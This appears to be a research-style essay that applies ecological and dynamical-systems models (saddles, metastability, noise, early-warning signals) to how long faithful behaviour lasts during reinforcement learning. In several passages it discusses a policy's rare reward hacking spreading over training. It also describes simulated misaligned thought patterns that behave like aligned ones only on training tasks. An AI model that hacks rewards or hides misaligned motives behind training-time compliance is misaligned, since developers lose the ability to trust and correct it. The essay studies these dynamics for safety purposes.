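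This detour can greatly extend the faithful period. For example, suppose a policy starts out failing 90% of the time, working faithfully 9% of the time and hacking 1% of the time. Under exact softmax policy gradient, faithful work passes 90% within about 20 units. Hacking briefly rises to 2%, then drops to about 0.3%, and doesn't catch up with faithful work until about 1,800 units. A policy that started with 99% faithful work and 1% hacking would have reached that point after 270 units. While the policy still fails sometimes, faithful work earns more than the average, and it gets most of the reinforcement because it is much more common than hacking.

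Mei and Osband (2026) give an example of what they call self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The policy moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to escape. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), the policy spent about 8 million updates near the wrong action. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem with a chain of states in which the best action's logit falls throughout an initial stage.

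These researchers consider the delay a defect. In the hacking example, however, the policy is stuck on the behaviour the developer wants, so a more efficient training method could shorten the safe period.

Mei and Osband propose such a method. It gives little weight to actions that are both rare and worse than average, which prevents failures from reinforcing the wrong action. They prove a bound on the escape time that grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the two actions' starting probabilities. But the bound is also inversely proportional to the total probability of all actions other than the one the policy is stuck on. If hacking is the only alternative, that total is p, and the escape still takes about 2.5/p. The method would therefore speed up the run that began with mostly failures much more than the one that began with 99% faithful work.

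Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. Geodesic simulated this with RLOO, which scores answers in groups as GRPO does. Runs from the same starting point spread out, and some ended up hacking even though the exact gradient would have kept them faithful over the same number of updates. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the spread.

Rare actions make this kind of training uneven. If the policy hacks once in 10,000 answers and each group has eight answers, only about 1 group in 1,250 contains a hack. When every answer in a group is faithful and earns the same reward, the group has no effect on the policy. The run could therefore look settled, then change after a few samples happen to contain hacks.

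### Rich-get-richer dynamics

Starting points matter even more when two behaviours earn the same reward. The replicator dynamic keeps their ratio constant, but under softmax policy gradient the ratio shifts towards the more common behaviour, because its logit grows in proportion to its probability. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic.

Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the ratio of behaviour A's probability to behaviour B's keeps growing if A and B tie for the best reward and some other behaviour earns less. The quantity v = exp(−θ) is smaller for more likely behaviours. Because A and B earn the same reward, the difference c = v_B − v_A stays constant. The ratio equals 1 + c/v_A, and it rises as training makes v_A smaller.

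For example, suppose a policy initially fails 90% of the time, succeeds by method A 6% of the time and succeeds by method B 4% of the time. Both methods earn the same reward, but by the time failures have fallen to 1%, A has reached about 91% and B only 8%.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the less common behaviour eventually disappears, but in this example it does. The three logits always add up to the same number, and the logit of failing falls without limit, so at least one of the others must rise without limit. Because the difference between v_A and v_B is constant, only A's logit can do this.

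The same dynamic applies to motives that produce the same behaviour in training. Geodesic simulated three training runs of a policy that mixes three patterns of thought: an ineffective one, an aligned one, and a misaligned one that produces the same behaviour as the aligned one only on training tasks. The runs started with different mixtures and performed indistinguishably in training, but only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern went on to behave well on other tasks.

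### Selecting among policies in a language model

Barzdukas and colleagues tested a related idea on real language models. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 1,500 examples written by two invented characters, Alice and Bob. The prompts were multiple-choice science questions labelled A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model began its answers as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

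They then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, and it came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on those labelled B fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions differed only in the label. Training on label B had the reverse effect. The result held with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

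The experiment also used 20 characters, each of whom answered questions with three of six labels. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one character who answered all three. In another version, the labels were years, and the researchers mixed three policies in the proportions 80%, 15% and 5%. These policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. After training on 2025 questions, the model used the second policy 81% of the time. After further training on 2026 questions, it used the third 96% of the time. Each round fixed the problem it addressed, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

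These shifts between years aren't long transients in the strict sense, because the researchers caused them by changing the training data. The experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can select among policies a model already has, though the researchers put those policies there and marked them with obvious labels. The experiments provide less evidence about how long this selection takes, because the rarest policies started at around 5%. That is too common to test whether a policy that starts at 1 in 10,000 would take 100 times as long to spread as one that starts at 1 in 100.

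### How far the classes apply to large networks

The ecological models track a few populations, while a large network has billions of weights. Zhang and colleagues found that those weights often keep moving after the loss has levelled off, so a network in a long transient need not be near a rest point. It makes more sense to look for these patterns in the probabilities of a few behaviours than in the weights.

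This simplification sometimes works. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares an equation for the average course of GRPO training with runs on a 3-billion-parameter model. The equation predicts that learning changes direction when one of its terms changes sign, and the runs showed the same switch on held-out questions. This supports using a small equation to predict the direction of learning, but estimating duration also requires predicting the speed correctly.

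**Saddles** carry over most naturally to large models. The main complication is that a large model can leave a saddle in many ways, and the fastest determines how long the transient lasts. In the replicator model, a habit that starts at a frequency of one in a million takes 69 time units to reach one half if its advantage is 0.2, but only 35 if its advantage is 0.4. A developer who has measured only the slower habit could therefore expect the safe period to last twice as long as it does.

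Training also has a clear counterpart to **slow–fast systems**. If one kind of prompt makes up a thousandth of the training data, the model may learn to handle it about a thousand times more slowly than if it trained only on such prompts, though learning from other prompts could shorten this slow phase. The phase would hardly be visible in the overall loss.

**Ghost attractors** are plausible when a developer slightly changes a trained model's reward, so that its old behaviour is no longer quite stable. To confirm this, the developer would need to repeat the run with several sizes of change. If the time to leave the old behaviour halved each time the distance past the tipping point quadrupled, that would fit the ghost formula.

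**Chaotic saddles** are less likely when a single model trains on a fixed objective. With exact gradients and very small steps, the loss can only fall, so the parameters can't keep returning to earlier values. Large steps, random batches or other learners can make the loss rise, so chaotic transients remain a concern for agents that train against each other.

The effect of **system size** doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. The exponential growth in duration comes from coupling many similar patches, each with its own complicated dynamics. Adding weights to a network isn't the same as adding patches, so these formulas are no reason to expect a model with ten times as many weights to have longer transients. A large population of interacting agents would be a closer match.

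Delay probably matters less in ordinary training. Optimisers that average past gradients typically do so over tens to thousands of updates, which is short compared with a long run.

The choice of optimiser could matter more. Adam, which is widely used for language models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. If the gradient were exact, this would cancel the slowdown for rare actions, and the log-odds of hacking would rise at a nearly constant rate. The safe period would then grow with log(1/p), as under the replicator dynamic, rather than with 1/p. Sampling noise would make the cancellation incomplete.

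Another reason for caution is that the softmax calculation gives every action its own logit, while a network shares weights across tasks. Hacking could therefore become more likely on a task where the model has never tried it. Mei and Osband give an example in which two states share one parameter and an action is mildly good in one state but disastrous in the other. Ordinary policy gradient learns to avoid the action, but an extreme version of their improved method converges to taking it one time in eleven.

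They also tested how a bad start affects a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained it to give the same wrong answer to every image for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then trained it on the correct answers by reinforcement learning for 10,000 steps. With ordinary policy gradient, the final error rose steadily with the length of the bad training, even though the network shared its weights across all images and used Adam. With their method, the length of the bad training hardly affected the error. This suggests that the starting point can affect how long a transient lasts in a real network, but it doesn't give a formula for the duration.

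Geodesic says that its toy models don't prove these effects occur in language models, and leaves open whether they would still occur with more actions, several tasks or a different way of representing the policy. Its wider research is about how far a good starting point protects a model through later reinforcement learning.

Ecologists can reconstruct a system's equations from measurements and then check whether its current state will last. In a version described by Morozov and colleagues, they write each equation as a sum of products of powers of the variables and look for the few terms that matter. If each variable can be raised to a power of up to three, an equation has 64 possible terms with three variables and about a trillion with 20. A developer could therefore use this method only on a handful of traits, and would have to choose the right ones before knowing which will change.

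## Measuring the effects of disturbances and noise

Most formulas for how long a transient lasts assume that nothing disturbs the system. But during training, random batches, changes of data and loss spikes constantly disturb the model. A developer therefore also needs to know how far one disturbance can push a model before it recovers, and how long apparently stable behaviour can last under continual small disturbances.

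### How a stable equilibrium can amplify a disturbance

A small displacement y from an equilibrium changes at the rate dy/dt = Ay. The matrix A is the Jacobian, which gives the effect of each variable on every variable's rate of change. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, the equilibrium is stable and every small displacement eventually dies out, although it can grow considerably first.

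*Reactivity* (Lutscher, 2019) describes two measures of this growth that the ecologists Michael Neubert and Hal Caswell proposed in 1997. The first, reactivity, is the highest relative rate at which any displacement can grow at the moment it occurs. The squared length of a displacement y changes at the rate yᵀ(A + Aᵀ)y, so its length grows at the relative rate yᵀHy / yᵀy, where H = (A + Aᵀ)/2 is the symmetric part of A. The maximum of this ratio, and therefore the reactivity, is the largest eigenvalue of H. The second, the amplification envelope, is the largest factor by which any displacement can have grown by time t.

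Suppose one player picks a number x and earns 10xy − x²/2, while another picks y and earns −y². The first player does best at ten times the second player's number, and the second does best at zero whatever the first does. If both follow the gradients of their own payoffs, then

dx/dt = −x + 10y

dy/dt = −2y

The Jacobian has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −2), and its eigenvalues are −1 and −2, so the equilibrium at zero is stable. The symmetric part has rows (−1, 5) and (5, −2), and its largest eigenvalue, the reactivity, is about 3.5.

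Suppose a disturbance moves the second player from 0 to 1 at time 0. Then y = e^(−2t) and x = 10(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)). By time ln 2, or about 0.69, the second player has returned to 0.25, but the first has moved out to 2.5. The total displacement is then about 2.5 times its original size, and it doesn't fall back to that size until about time 2.2.

The displacement (0, 1) is the difference between two eigenvectors, (10, 0) and (10, −1), which decay at rates 1 and 2. These long vectors almost cancel at first, but the second decays faster, so their difference grows. This can only happen if the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. A matrix with perpendicular eigenvectors is called normal, and a stable equilibrium with a normal Jacobian never amplifies a displacement.

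Reactivity predicts the size of the peak poorly because it measures only the initial growth rate in the fastest-growing direction. In the example, that direction moves both players by similar amounts, whereas the second player's slip makes the total displacement shrink very briefly before it grows. Reactivity also depends on the units. If we measure x in units ten times as large, the 10 in the matrix becomes a 1 and the reactivity falls to about −0.8, although the eigenvalues don't change. A developer who uses reactivity should therefore first choose units in which equal distances matter equally, such as percentage points of each trait.

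The Kreiss constant gives a lower bound on the peak:

K = max over z of Re(z) · ‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖,

where z ranges over complex numbers with positive real part. (Strictly, K is the least upper bound.) For a positive real z, the matrix z(zI − A)⁻¹ is a weighted average of the system's response at all later times, with weights that fade as e^(−zt). An average can't be larger than the largest thing in it, so the peak of the amplification envelope must be at least K. In the example K is about 1.87 and the true peak is about 2.56. An upper bound comes from the condition number of the eigenvectors, which measures how close to parallel they are. Here it is about 20, far above the true peak.

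Training moves in discrete steps, so the relevant matrix J multiplies the displacement at each update. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the bound for this case, with |z| − 1 in place of the real part of z and z ranging over complex numbers with |z| > 1.

### Amplification in games and optimisers

When a single model follows the gradient of a single loss, the Jacobian is minus the Hessian, which is symmetric and therefore normal. With several learners, the rows of the Jacobian come from different learners' payoffs. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) explains that the Jacobian can then be non-symmetric and have complex eigenvalues.

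Asymmetry alone doesn't cause amplification. In the earlier game with payoffs xy − cx²/2 and −xy − cy²/2, the players' effects on each other are 1 and −1. These cancel in the symmetric part, leaving a reactivity of −c. If the reactivity is negative everywhere, the game is strictly monotone and the distance to equilibrium always shrinks. Large amplification requires lopsided influence, as when the first player responds strongly to the second but the second ignores the first.

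The players' learning rates also affect how far a disturbance moves them, because each rate multiplies a row of the Jacobian. If the second player in the example learns ten times more slowly, the same disturbance moves the first player as far as 6.7 instead of 2.5. If the second player learns ten times faster, the first player gets only as far as 0.43. According to *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020), changing the learning rates can also make a stable equilibrium unstable or an unstable one stable.

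Some optimisers amplify disturbances even with a single loss. Momentum methods add part of the previous step to each new one, so the state includes a velocity as well as the weights. *Transient growth of accelerated optimization algorithms* (Mohammadi, Samuelson and Jovanović, 2021) studies two such methods, heavy-ball and Nesterov's, on quadratic losses, using the settings that give the fastest eventual convergence. At those settings two eigenvalues coincide, and the worst-case error after t steps is roughly proportional to tρᵗ, with ρ slightly below 1. The factor t dominates at first, so the error grows before it decays, peaking after about −1/ln ρ steps.

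The peak error and the time to reach it both grow with the square root of the condition number, the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its smallest. For a condition number of 1,000, the bounds give a worst error of 7.5 to 9 times the starting error after about 16 steps for the heavy-ball method, and 13 to 15 times after about 27 steps for Nesterov's method. Plain gradient descent with a suitable step size shows no such growth.

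The starting error combines two successive positions, because each momentum update depends on both. If the two positions are the same, the optimiser starts at rest, and on quadratic losses the error doesn't grow under Nesterov's method, though it still does under heavy-ball. If a developer changes the objective halfway through a run without resetting the momentum, the new stage doesn't start at rest, so the first few dozen updates after the change are a bad time to measure a trait.

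Evidence from neural networks is more limited. Ghosh shows that Adam's update is also non-normal unless the Hessian commutes with the matrix Adam uses to rescale the gradient. In a worked example with one weight and momentum, a single update can multiply the size of the state by 5.1, although the system is stable. But that state combines the weight with its momentum, which are in different units. Starting at rest from a displacement of 1, the weight goes to 0.10, −0.80 and −0.89, then decays. Its magnitude never exceeds 1, so all the growth is in the momentum.

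Ghosh also trained a 241-parameter network for 600 steps and detected nine loss spikes, all in the first 95 steps. The condition number of the eigenvectors was mostly between 50 and 500 during the spikes and between 10 and 30 afterwards. However, the step size was about 1.7 times the classical stability limit, so the spikes may be ordinary instability rather than the amplification of disturbances by a stable system. Sharpness crossed its threshold 23 to 85 steps before individual spikes, while the condition number gave no warning of the first two.

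A developer can measure amplification without computing eigenvectors by copying a checkpoint, disturbing one copy slightly, training both on the same batches and recording the gap between their traits at each step. This gives the response to one disturbance, while the amplification envelope is the maximum response over all possible disturbances. In a model with billions of weights, a few random disturbances will probably miss the direction that is amplified most, so it makes sense to include disturbances that are likely in practice, such as a batch of unusual data.

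### Metastable states and escape times

In a real run, the next disturbance usually arrives before the model has recovered from the last. If constant random noise disturbs the second player in the example, the first player's typical distance from equilibrium is nearly six times the second's. Both stay near the equilibrium if the noise is weak, but if there is another attractor, noise will eventually move the system to it.

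Noise eventually ends a metastable state, but only after a time that is long compared with the observation. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011), in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, define a probability distribution as (ε, T)-metastable if a process that starts from it has a distribution within ε of it for at least T steps. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

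If we start many copies of a training run and discard each copy when it leaves a given region, the distribution of the remaining copies typically settles to a quasi-stationary distribution. From then on, the same fraction of the remaining copies leaves at every step, as with the chaotic saddles described earlier.

The stag hunt shows how escape times depend on noise. In logit dynamics, one randomly chosen player reconsiders at each step and picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × payoff). A large β means that players nearly always choose the better action, so 1/β measures the noise. If both players are hunting hare, the one who reconsiders can earn 3 from hare or 1 from stag. The probability of choosing stag is

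e^β / (e^β + e^(3β)) = 1/(1 + e^(2β)).

The average wait for an event with probability q per step is 1/q steps, so the players hunt hare together for 1 + e^(2β) steps on average. In general, the average stay at an equilibrium is 1 + e^(βδ) steps, where the barrier height δ is the payoff a player loses by deviating. The exponent is the barrier height divided by the noise level, 1/β. A player who leaves the stag equilibrium loses only 1, so its barrier is half as high as the hare equilibrium's.

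| β | Average stay, both hunting stag | Average stay, both hunting hare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 steps | 56 steps |
| 5 | 149 steps | 22,000 steps |
| 10 | 22,000 steps | 490 million steps |

The players go straight back after about half of these departures, so reaching the other equilibrium takes roughly twice as long as leaving the first. With β = 5, players who start out hunting stag together have an 87% chance of not leaving that equilibrium in the first 20 steps. But in the long run, they spend 99% of their time hunting hare together.

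Behaviour lasts much longer on average than a developer could vouch for it. With β = 5, two hare hunters keep hunting hare for 22,000 steps on average, but the chance that they have stopped reaches 5% after only about 1,100 steps.

The same exponential appears when a system moves continuously. Suppose it rolls downhill on a landscape U while noise of strength D shakes it. In the long run, the probability of finding it at a point of height U is proportional to exp(−U/D). The top of a barrier of height ΔU is therefore exp(ΔU/D) times less likely than the bottom of the valley, and crossings are correspondingly rare. Predicted escape times are thus very sensitive to errors in ΔU/D. If ΔU/D is 20, overestimating the barrier by 10% makes the predicted time about seven times too long.

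Smaller steps and larger batches generally reduce the noise in neural-network training, so a cooldown could lock a model into whichever metastable state it occupies when the cooldown begins. The behaviour would then look very stable in the finished model but could disappear if someone resumed training with larger steps. The noise in real training varies by location and direction, so the formula is useful for judging what might happen but not for calculating the escape time.

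### How noise changes the length of a transient

Noise can shorten, lengthen or create a transient. *Effects of stochasticity on the length and behaviour of ecological transients* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) collects cases of each.

Near a saddle, noise that is independent from moment to moment usually shortens the stay by pushing the system off the path that leads in. In the earlier example with λ = 0.1, a system that started 0.0001 from the incoming path took 92 units of time to leave. If noise adds random displacements of about 0.001 per unit of time, the stay falls to about 65. Starting even closer to the path would hardly lengthen the stay, because the noise soon moves the system farther than the difference in starting distance. Noise can also cause a long transient by pushing a system close to a saddle it would otherwise have missed.

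Noise can lengthen a transient by repeatedly pushing a system in the same direction, which can hold it near a saddle or a ghost attractor. Noise can also sustain the oscillations of predator and prey populations around a stable equilibrium. These oscillations slowly die out without noise, but random changes in the environment can keep them going indefinitely. An analysis combining data and models found that seemingly chaotic fluctuations in the Dungeness crab population on the west coast of the United States were long returns to a stable equilibrium after random disturbances.

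Noise can create long transients in a system with two attractors. Hastings and colleagues simulated a population with one stable state near zero and another near its maximum. With a noise level of 0.1, the population stayed near whichever state it started in. At 0.6, it spent long periods near one state before switching to the other. At 5, it varied across the whole range and no longer had distinct states. Of these three noise levels, only 0.6 produced long transients.

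Noise can also make a system collapse earlier. In models of plants and their pollinators, high abundance is stable until the species' death rate passes a tipping point, but with noise the whole network can collapse before that point. The time to collapse typically follows an exponential distribution, with a shorter average when the noise is stronger. Researchers also found these early collapses in four real-world networks. For a developer, this means a behaviour that is stable under the exact training equations can still be temporary in practice.

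Large, regular disturbances can instead hold a system away from where it would otherwise settle. For example, a fishery that harvests the same amount every year can keep a fish stock well below its unharvested level. Hastings and colleagues point out that regular kicks of the right size can hold a system at any chosen state, regardless of where its attractors are. Repeated rounds of safety training between other training stages could act in this way. A model might then pass the same tests after every round, but drift away from that behavior once the rounds stopped.

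### Intermediate horizons in economics

Economists met the same problem when they added noise to models of learning, because the limit of a noisy process can be quite different from anything that players do in a reasonable time. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, separate four horizons:

- In the short run, behaviour has hardly moved from where it started.
- In the medium run, it begins to respond to the payoffs.
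- In the long run, it may reach an equilibrium, and the starting point determines which one.
- In the ultralong run, random shocks move it back and forth between equilibria, and the starting point no longer matters.

The appropriate mathematical method depends on the time horizon. Binmore, Samuelson and Vaughan (1995), in *Musical Chairs*, found that the replicator dynamic is a good approximation for a large population over a finite time, but needed other methods for the infinite-time limit. The names for these horizons can mislead, because Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, use "long-run equilibrium" for what Binmore and Samuelson would place in the ultralong run.

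In the model of Mailath and colleagues, players normally choose the best response but occasionally switch at random, or mutate. To leave an equilibrium, enough players must mutate at the same time. Binmore and Samuelson consider 100 players, of whom 33 must mutate together, each with a probability of 0.001 per period. The chance of this is around 3 in 10⁷³. The expected wait is about 10⁷² periods, so a prediction about the ultralong run would be useless in this case.

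Binmore and Samuelson's own model has the same population and mutation rate but an expected wait of only about 300,000 periods. Its players abandon a strategy when their payoff disappoints them, which can happen by bad luck, and then usually copy someone else. One mutation is enough to introduce the other strategy, and a series of ordinary learning errors can then spread it through the population. Halving the mutation rate roughly doubles the wait in their model but multiplies the wait in the other model by more than 8 billion. If mutations are rare enough, the ratio between the two waits grows without limit as the population gets larger.

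The form of the noise can also change which equilibrium is selected. In two-action games with two stable equilibria, the model of Mailath and colleagues selects the one with the larger basin of attraction. In Binmore and Samuelson's model, the system leaves a basin one step at a time against the payoffs, so selection depends on how strongly the payoffs oppose each step as well as on the number of steps. Their model sometimes selects the equilibrium with the higher payoff even if its basin is smaller. Reinforcement learning from small samples also goes wrong through many small errors, so it seems closer to their model than to one with rare simultaneous jumps.

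*Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* (Izquierdo et al., 2007) reaches a related conclusion about a single pair of learners that follow the Bush–Mosteller rule, repeating actions that satisfied them and avoiding those that didn't. The learners' transient behaviour can differ substantially from their behaviour in the limit, which the equation for their average motion generally can't describe.

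In Cross learning, a simple relative of this rule, the average motion in matching pennies circles the equilibrium. But chance eventually leads both players to pure strategies, which neither can leave because the winner repeats the action and the loser receives no reward to learn from. If each update moves a probability by at most 0.001, one lap takes about 13,000 rounds, while the random errors take roughly a million rounds to become as large as the orbit. The equation for the average motion is therefore accurate for the first few laps, but it wrongly predicts that the players will keep circling.

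Roth and Erev saw a similar separation in their simulations of the ultimatum game. They compared three versions of their learning model. The first dropped any strategy whose probability fell below 1%, the second kept players experimenting with neighbouring strategies, and the third also made them gradually forget old payoffs. Starting from random strategies, the three versions gave similar results until about round 10,000. By round 1,000,000, the version with forgetting had reached the perfect equilibrium in all five simulations, and the other two had not.

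The approach was slow because proposers learned faster than responders. A responder who rejects a very high demand loses little, so has little reason to change. The proposer loses a lot and soon stops making such demands, which gives the responder even fewer chances to learn to accept them. For these models, Roth and Erev put the start of the intermediate term in the tens of rounds, when the learning curve flattens. In the ultimatum game, the intermediate term could last for thousands or even hundreds of thousands of rounds.

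They also argued that a learning model is most reliable while behaviour is changing quickly. Once the curve is flat, weak forces that the model leaves out have time to dominate. None of the yearly labour markets Roth had studied had gone more than 50 years without changing enough to become a different game. Similarly, a language model's training rarely keeps the same data and objective long enough for the limit to matter.

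### Which results give usable times

The two-player formula from Auletta and colleagues gives a specific number of steps once the payoffs and noise are known, and the bounds for momentum methods do the same once the condition number is known. Roth and Erev also report specific times, but these come from simulations and hold only for the games and settings they simulated. Binmore and Samuelson's figure of 300,000 periods applies to one example. Their general theorem establishes only that the speed of convergence is proportional to the mutation rate when that rate is small, and it leaves the constant unknown. Izquierdo and colleagues' warning about the average motion does not by itself give a time.

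For games with many players, Auletta and colleagues show only how fast the relevant times grow with the number of players. If every player wants to match every other and the noise is low enough, a population that agrees on one action stays that way for longer than any polynomial in the number of players. A population that starts with a large enough majority reaches agreement in polynomial time. For 100 players, both results are consistent with a thousand steps or a billion. The analysis can still estimate which action the players will settle on. When players stand in a ring, match only their neighbours and like both actions equally, the probability that everyone ends up on an action for a long time is close to the share who started with it.

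In another of their games, players earn more only if they all choose the same action. Until they are nearly unanimous, nobody has a reason to prefer either action, so they choose at random. With 30 players and two actions, reaching unanimity by chance takes hundreds of millions of steps. Each combination of choices disappears almost at once, but the distribution over combinations is metastable. A neural network whose weights keep moving while its traits stay steady could be in a similar state. Testing whether individual weights have stopped moving would not show how long that state will last.

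A developer can estimate the rate at which a language model loses a behaviour by counting how many training branches lose it, even though nobody can yet measure the height of the barrier to escape. Suppose 20 branches from a checkpoint each train for 5,000 steps and none loses the behaviour. If the chance of losing it is the same at every step, the developer can be 95% confident that this chance is below about 3 in 100,000 per step. A branch then has at most about a 14% chance of losing the behaviour in the next 5,000 steps. Many short runs can substitute for one long run in this way only if the surviving branches have reached a quasi-stationary distribution. Near a saddle or a ghost attractor, the chance of leaving rises during the run, and all 20 branches could lose the behaviour at about the same time, soon after the test ends.

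## Predicting later behaviour from checkpoints

A developer who can't run many branches has to predict the rest of a run from the checkpoints already saved. A flat or steady series of measurements is weak evidence about what comes next, because some networks keep one solution for a long time and then switch to another. Researchers have studied these switches mostly in small networks, which they have enough compute to train well past the usual stopping point.

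### Networks that replace one solution with another

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without a change to its weights. Researchers had generally assumed that a model keeps this ability once it acquires it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on a 12-layer transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Each training sequence showed eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, then a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from them. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels in its weights.

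To see which strategy the model was using, they replaced the labels in some test sequences with 0 and 1, assigned at random. Memorised labels are useless there, so only a model that uses the examples in the sequence can beat 50%. In runs of up to 50 million steps, accuracy on this test rose to a peak and then declined until the ability had disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had used the same settings but stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so they saw only the rise.

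Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the decline. Adding more characters made the decline more gradual, and making some characters moderately more common than others delayed it. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a two-layer network and worked out its mechanism in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They added a test that swaps the labels of the two characters in the prompt, so a model gets every question right if it copies from the prompt and every question wrong if it relies on memorised labels. The network's final strategy was a hybrid in which it recalled a character's memorised label but could use it only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training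 sequences, and the balance shifted gradually from one to the other, so a developer running the swap test would have had ample warning of the change.

The two strategies shared most of the second layer, and the switch between them happened in the first layer. When the researchers replaced the second-layer weights of earlier checkpoints with those from the end of training, behaviour hardly changed, except very early in the run. The slower strategy also helped the faster one appear. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a fresh network learned very slowly, but one that started with the finished second layer learned quickly.

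Their toy model of this race has four vectors to learn. Vector a belongs to in-context learning, d belongs to the hybrid, and both strategies need b and c. Stars mark the correct values, and the loss is

(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

Because of the product, either strategy can reduce the loss, while the last term penalises having both at once. Since d is longer than a, it takes longer to learn, so a grows faster at first. If μ is positive, though, the hybrid can bring the loss to zero but in-context learning can't, so d eventually replaces a, which returns to zero. If μ is zero, the strategy that is learned faster remains.

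This suggested that removing in-context learning's disadvantage would make it last. In the original data, the matching characters in the prompt were different drawings from the one the model had to label. When Singh and colleagues made them identical, in-context learning persisted in the small network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. Correctly predicting the effect of a change in the data is better evidence of understanding than fitting a curve to the original run. In both the toy model and the real network, the hybrid strategy got slightly worse for a short time as in-context learning was forming, before it became dominant, so a fitted curve could have predicted the wrong outcome.

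*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem whose ideal solutions are known. Two-layer transformers saw pairs of inputs and outputs linked by a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and predicted each output from the pairs before it. Each run drew its rules from a fixed set. One solution is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule. The other memorises the set and finds the rule in it that fits best, which is more accurate on those rules but less accurate on new ones.

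With 16 to 128 rules in the set, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorising solution. Their loss on new rules therefore fell and then rose. With 256 rules, the rise was only partial. With 362 or more, they stayed close to ridge regression until the runs ended at 150,000 steps.

| Rules in the training set | Step with the lowest loss on new rules |
|---|---|
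| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 46 | 3,300 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |

A power law fitted to the first three rows would put the turning point for 64 rules at about step 3,700, but it came at step 9,200. The times also come from a single seed. The step size was still rising until step 50,000, so all the turning points came during the warm-up, and another schedule could have moved them.

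Carroll and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In Bayesian inference from n data points, the log-odds of a simple solution u against a complex solution v are approximately

n(ℓᵥ − ℓᵤ) + (λᵥ − λᵤ) ln n,

where ℓ is a solution's loss and λ is its complexity, roughly its effective number of parameters. The first term favours the more accurate solution and grows in proportion to n. The second favours the simpler one but grows only with ln n. If the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.001 and its complexity is higher by 20, the simple solution stays ahead until about 250,000 data points. If the difference in loss is half as large, it stays ahead until about 530,000.

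A late switch can therefore happen without any change in the data or the objective. The formula can't yet be used for forecasting, because gradient training isn't Bayesian inference. The formula also implies that the memorising solution should always dominate eventually, but the transformers with the most rules showed no sign of this.

Grokking is a switch in the other direction, from memorised answers to a general solution. In 2022, Alethea Power and other researchers trained small transformers on division modulo 97. In the best-known run, the model answered nearly all its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but it showed little improvement on held-out questions until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to master them. Training accuracy could not be used to predict this improvement because it was already near its maximum.

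Measurements inside the network can reveal a coming change before accuracy does. In 2023, Neel Nanda and other researchers reverse-engineered a transformer that had learned modular addition. They found that the general algorithm had formed gradually over thousands of epochs. Accuracy on held-out questions jumped only afterwards, while the network was discarding its memorised answers. But the researchers could design these measurements only because they had already worked out which algorithm the finished network used, and a developer watching for an unknown change wouldn't know that.

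### Early-warning signals

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for statistics that warn of a switch even when nobody knows the mechanism. Marten Scheffer and other researchers reviewed the main ones in an influential 2009 paper. Most depend on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers from disturbances more and more slowly as its equilibrium loses stability.

Suppose a small displacement from equilibrium shrinks at rate k while random noise adds variance σ² per unit of time. If we measure the system once per unit of time, the correlation between consecutive measurements (the lag-1 autocorrelation) is e^(−k), and the variance of the measurements is σ²/(2k). As k approaches zero, the autocorrelation approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit.

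The equation dx/dt = e + x², used earlier for ghost attractors, shows how this works before the tipping point. When e is negative, the stable rest point is at −√(−e) and the recovery rate is 2√(−e). As e rises from −1 to −0.01, the recovery rate falls from 2 to 0.2, the autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.82, and the variance grows tenfold.

To look for this in a training run, a developer would record a trait at equally spaced checkpoints and subtract a smooth trend. They would then take a window of, say, 30 checkpoints and compute the variance of the deviations and the correlation of each deviation with the next. Moving the window along the run shows whether both numbers are rising.

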